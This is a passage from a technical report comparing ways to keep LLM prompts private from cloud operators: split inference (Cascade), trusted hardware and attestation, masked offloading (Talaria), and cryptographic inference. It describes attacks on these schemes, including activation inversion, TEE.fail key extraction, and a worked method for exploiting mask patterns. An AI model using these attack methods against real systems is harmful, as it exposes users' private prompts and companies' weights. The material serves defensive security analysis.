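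Larger layouts rule out this search. Thomas and colleagues found good protection with eight or more parties and clusters of eight or more tokens, which leaves at least 56 unknown tokens between clusters. An attacker would then have to train a model to fill the gaps. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues tested this in a blog post, also called *Cascade*, by training Gemma-2-2B to reconstruct the prompt from one party's activations after the first layer. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores, where 1 is a perfect copy.

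| Tokens per cluster | 4 parties | 8 parties | 12 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The computers that handle attention can expose more of the prompt, because each receives data from two groups of positions. Thomas and colleagues therefore divide the groups further for this step. With eight parties and a four-way division, the score for an attention computer was 0.24, close to the 0.22 for an ordinary party. But this division creates 32 groups, which form 496 pairs. If each pair needs its own computer, the network needs hundreds of computers, whereas the largest speed test used 18.

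Longer clusters reduce the average score but let each party read longer passages. Eight consecutive tokens can easily contain a full name or a password. Thomas and colleagues advise against using Cascade alone when every token must stay secret, and suggest combining it with secure multi-party computation. The party that holds the last position can also calculate the model's next token, so it learns part of the answer.

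Parties that collude can combine their tokens. If P and Q did so in the example above, they would be missing only tokens 5 and 6, and finding those might again take about 10,000 guesses. With eight parties and clusters of eight tokens, two evenly spaced parties together hold the same tokens as one party in a four-party layout. Judging by the table, their score would rise from 0.22 to 0.36. All eight parties together could read the prompt directly. Thomas and colleagues analyse each computer separately, but in an open network one operator could join under several names.

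Changing the layout for every request would also be a mistake if the user often sends the same text. A party that receives a random eighth of the positions each time would read about 74 percent of the text over ten requests.

Cascade is much faster than cryptographic systems. With eight parties, it processed a 128-token prompt through BERT-Large in 1.58 seconds, while two cryptographic systems took 74 and 141 seconds. Without protection, the model took 0.27 seconds. Cascade sent about 0.2 gigabytes of data, while the cryptographic systems sent 27 and 33. On Llama-2-7B, Cascade took 12.7 seconds, while Puma, one of the cryptographic systems, takes about 55 minutes. But the Llama-2-7B test of Cascade used only two parties, far fewer than its designers recommend.

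### Running the model in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment hides a computation from the cloud operator, but a user on the other side of the world needs proof that one is really running. Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *SpliTEE*, describe the usual method, called remote attestation:

1. The hardware calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of the code it has loaded, and signs it with a secret key.
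2. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
3. The user compares the hash with that of the code they expected.

If everything matches, the user sends the prompt through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment. Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is safe. If the expected program writes every prompt to an ordinary log file, the hash still matches, so someone also has to inspect the program.

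The simplest design runs the whole model inside protected hardware, so no readable activations leave it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this kind of hardware, cites slowdowns of 4 to 8 percent for Nvidia's H100 graphics processor. It adds that the figures come from particular workloads and that nobody has measured the slowdown comprehensively for large models. Batan Arachchige and colleagues are more sceptical of protected graphics processors, pointing out that Nvidia has published few details and that some sources say the processor's own memory is not encrypted.

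Physical access is a serious weakness because the cloud operator has the machines. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same output, and the researchers used these repetitions to extract secret attestation keys. Someone with such a key can forge the proof that a machine is protected, which also undermines attestation for Nvidia's processors. Another attack from that autumn, Battering RAM, used a device costing about $50 on servers with older memory.

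Hardware can also leak information through its timing, memory use or emissions. *When Agents Handle Secrets* notes that an outsider may see the regular sequence of memory accesses as a model generates text. It adds that nobody has systematically studied such leaks for language models in protected hardware. Encrypting memory would not by itself stop electromagnetic emissions like those Alhalawani and colleagues recorded from an unprotected Raspberry Pi.

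### Sending out only the heavy multiplications

Many trusted execution environments run on ordinary processors, which are slow for language models. Like GELO, some designs therefore send only the large multiplications to an unprotected graphics processor. To hide an activation x, the protected processor adds a random mask r. The graphics processor multiplies the sum by the weights W and returns (x + r)W, and the protected processor subtracts rW to recover xW. Unlike the noise in ordinary defences, the mask therefore doesn't harm the answer. But calculating rW takes as much work as calculating xW, which the design was supposed to spare the protected processor.

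Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested this approach on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Without masks, an inverter reconstructed prompts with about 80 percent accuracy from the data sent to the graphics processor. With masks based on differential privacy, its reconstructions resembled the real prompts no more than unrelated prompts resemble each other, even after it was trained on masked data. The system was nearly twice as fast as running the whole model on the protected processor. Mask size is limited because adding and then subtracting a huge number loses small digits, so the researchers chose a privacy level that kept these errors too small to affect the answer.

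*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a system that also keeps the cloud company's weights secret from the customer. A protected machine handles steps that need no weights, such as computing attention scores, and the company's graphics processors do the multiplications that use the weights.

The protected machine sends the company a fixed matrix B once and receives BW, so it doesn't have to calculate the effect of every mask from scratch. For each step, it draws a new secret matrix A and uses M = AB as the mask. The mask's effect is MW = A(BW), which the machine can calculate without knowing W.

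Luo and colleagues' classifier recovered 97.56 percent of prompt tokens without Talaria and 1.34 percent with it, averaged over four kinds of text. For the model's responses, the share fell from 97.51 to 1.25 percent. Against Talaria, Qu and colleagues' optimisation attack recovered only 0.45 percent of the tokens in one set of prompts. Talaria did not change the model's answers. For comparison, Huang and colleagues tested an earlier design that processes only the prompt in protected hardware, and the classifier still recovered 97.51 percent of the response.

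But the published formula for the masks has a weakness that none of these attacks seems to use. Suppose B is (1, 1, 0), the activation is (1, 0, 2), and the secret multiplier is 5, so the company receives (6, 5, 2). Because the company knows B, it knows that the mask added the same amount to the first two numbers and nothing to the third. It therefore learns that the activation's first number is 1 larger than its second, and that its third is 2. It could then search for the prompt token by token, checking each guess against these facts.

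If B has m rows and an activation has d numbers, at least d − m exact combinations of those numbers remain visible. Talaria requires m to be smaller than d, because otherwise the protected machine could calculate the secret weights from B and BW. Masks of this form therefore can't fully hide both the prompt and the weights. Huang and colleagues warn in their appendix that an attacker can recover exact information unless the masks cover every direction, which AB doesn't do. This is an inference from the formula, and the actual program may create its masks differently.

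*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) describes an attack that shows such patterns matter in practice. It targets related systems, which protect a company's model on a customer's device. To save time, these systems build every mask from a small, fixed set of secret vectors, such as ten, whose effects they have calculated in advance.

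The attacker first sends zeros, so that the output contains only the mask. After collecting a few more outputs than there are secret vectors, the attacker can work out all the directions that the masks can take. The attacker then filters out those directions and sends inputs that each have a single 1 in a different place, to see where each number ends up. This reveals the secret order in which the system shuffled the weights. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama-3-8B in about six minutes, and report that the method also works on models with 405 billion parameters.

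The attack by Saini and colleagues recovered model secrets rather than prompts. In Talaria, however, the cloud company wouldn't have to discover the directions, because it receives B at the start. Using completely new masks would stop the Saini attack but raise the wait for the first word of an answer from 3.6 to 187 seconds. A system could prepare single-use masks in advance, but it would still have to do the slow calculation for each one.

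### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography removes the need to trust a chip. In secure multi-party computation, two parties could split the number 5 into 12 and −7. To multiply it by 3, each party multiplies its own part, giving 36 and −21, which add up to 15. This doesn't work for a function like max(0, x), because max(0, 12) + max(0, −7) is 12 rather than 5. A language model contains a great many such functions, and the parties have to exchange messages to calculate them.

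Homomorphic encryption lets a single server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt. It needs few messages but much more computation.

With either method, nobody outside the user's control receives a readable activation, so the inversion attacks have no activations to invert. An observer may still learn how long the prompt and the answer are. Colluding parties may be able to recombine the split numbers, and most systems assume that everyone follows the protocol.

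The main obstacle is computing time. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems from papers published between 2022 and 2026. The largest model that researchers had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. The table gives published times for generating one token with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and projected times for larger models.

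| Method | 7–13 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties, plus a dealer that supplies keys (SIGMA) | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three parties (Puma) | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties with homomorphic encryption (BumbleBee) | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, averaged over 32 requests (NEXUS) | 52 seconds | 8 minutes | 44 minutes |
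| Homomorphic encryption, a single request (NEXUS, estimated) | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

At 164 seconds per token, a 100-token answer would take more than four and a half hours. Without protection, a 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in a fraction of a second.

SIGMA looks fastest partly because its times leave out preparation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the dealer would have to supply about 1.4 terabytes of keys for each query, which would take 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems had directly comparable results, so the table can't be read as a ranking. The table does show that none of these methods is close to practical for a chatbot that runs a large model.

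### When raw activations must be kept

Researchers sometimes need raw activations, for example to investigate a failure they can't reproduce. The company should then protect the activations at least as carefully as the prompts. The following rules come from ordinary security practice and the attacks described above, not from experiments on activation stores.

If the company encrypts each customer's activations with a different key, a thief who gets the files and one key can read only one customer's data. This helps little if a single program can fetch every key, because an intruder could take over that program. A separate service should hold the keys and limit how many anyone can request. Destroying a customer's key also makes backups of that customer's activations unreadable, as long as no copy of the key survives.

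**Short retention.** With steady traffic, a store that keeps activations for 30 days holds about 4 percent as much as one that keeps them for two years, so an intruder who copies the whole store gets far less.

**Access logs.** The company should record who opens which customer's activations in logs that the store's administrators can't change. Logs don't prevent theft, but the company can use them to identify which customers to warn. Someone has to check them, since the three companies in Dragos's bait experiment learned of the thefts only from outsiders. A company could set similar bait by storing activations of invented prompts that contain unique passwords. If anyone tried one of those passwords, the company would know that someone had recovered a prompt.

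**Joint deletion.** When the company deletes a prompt, it also has to delete the activations, the KV cache and any compressed copies, including those it gave to researchers. It can do this only if it records where each copy went.

The company can also store fewer activations. If it needs only the last activation from a 500-token prompt, it should not keep the other 499, because the token-by-token search depends on them.

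### The designs compared

| Design | Who sees what | Attacks that remain | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or noisy totals | The partner sees labels or counts | Detectors that test for private topics; leaks from detector weights | Very low | Proof for the noise; inference for the rest |
| Cascade with eight parties | Each party reads about an eighth of the tokens | Collusion; models that fill the gaps; secrets within one cluster | About six to eight times the normal running time on BERT | Its designers' tests, mostly on small models |
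| Whole model in protected hardware | The operator sees encrypted data, its size and its timing | Physical attacks; side channels; unsafe code inside | 4–8% slower on an H100 in some tests | Practical demonstrations of both the protection and physical attacks |
| Masked multiplications, as in Talaria | The operator sees masked activations | Patterns in the masks; attacks on the hardware | Slower than no protection, faster than a protected processor alone | Its designers' tests, which did not target the patterns |
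| Cryptography | The other parties see random-looking or encrypted numbers | Collusion in some systems; visible text lengths | From 23 seconds to 28 minutes per token at 7–13 billion parameters | Mathematical proofs under stated assumptions; tests up to 13 billion parameters |
| Raw activations under strict storage rules | Anyone with the files and keys can often recover the prompts | Every inversion attack that suits the stored data | Storage, key management and staff time | Strong for the attacks; inference for the rules |
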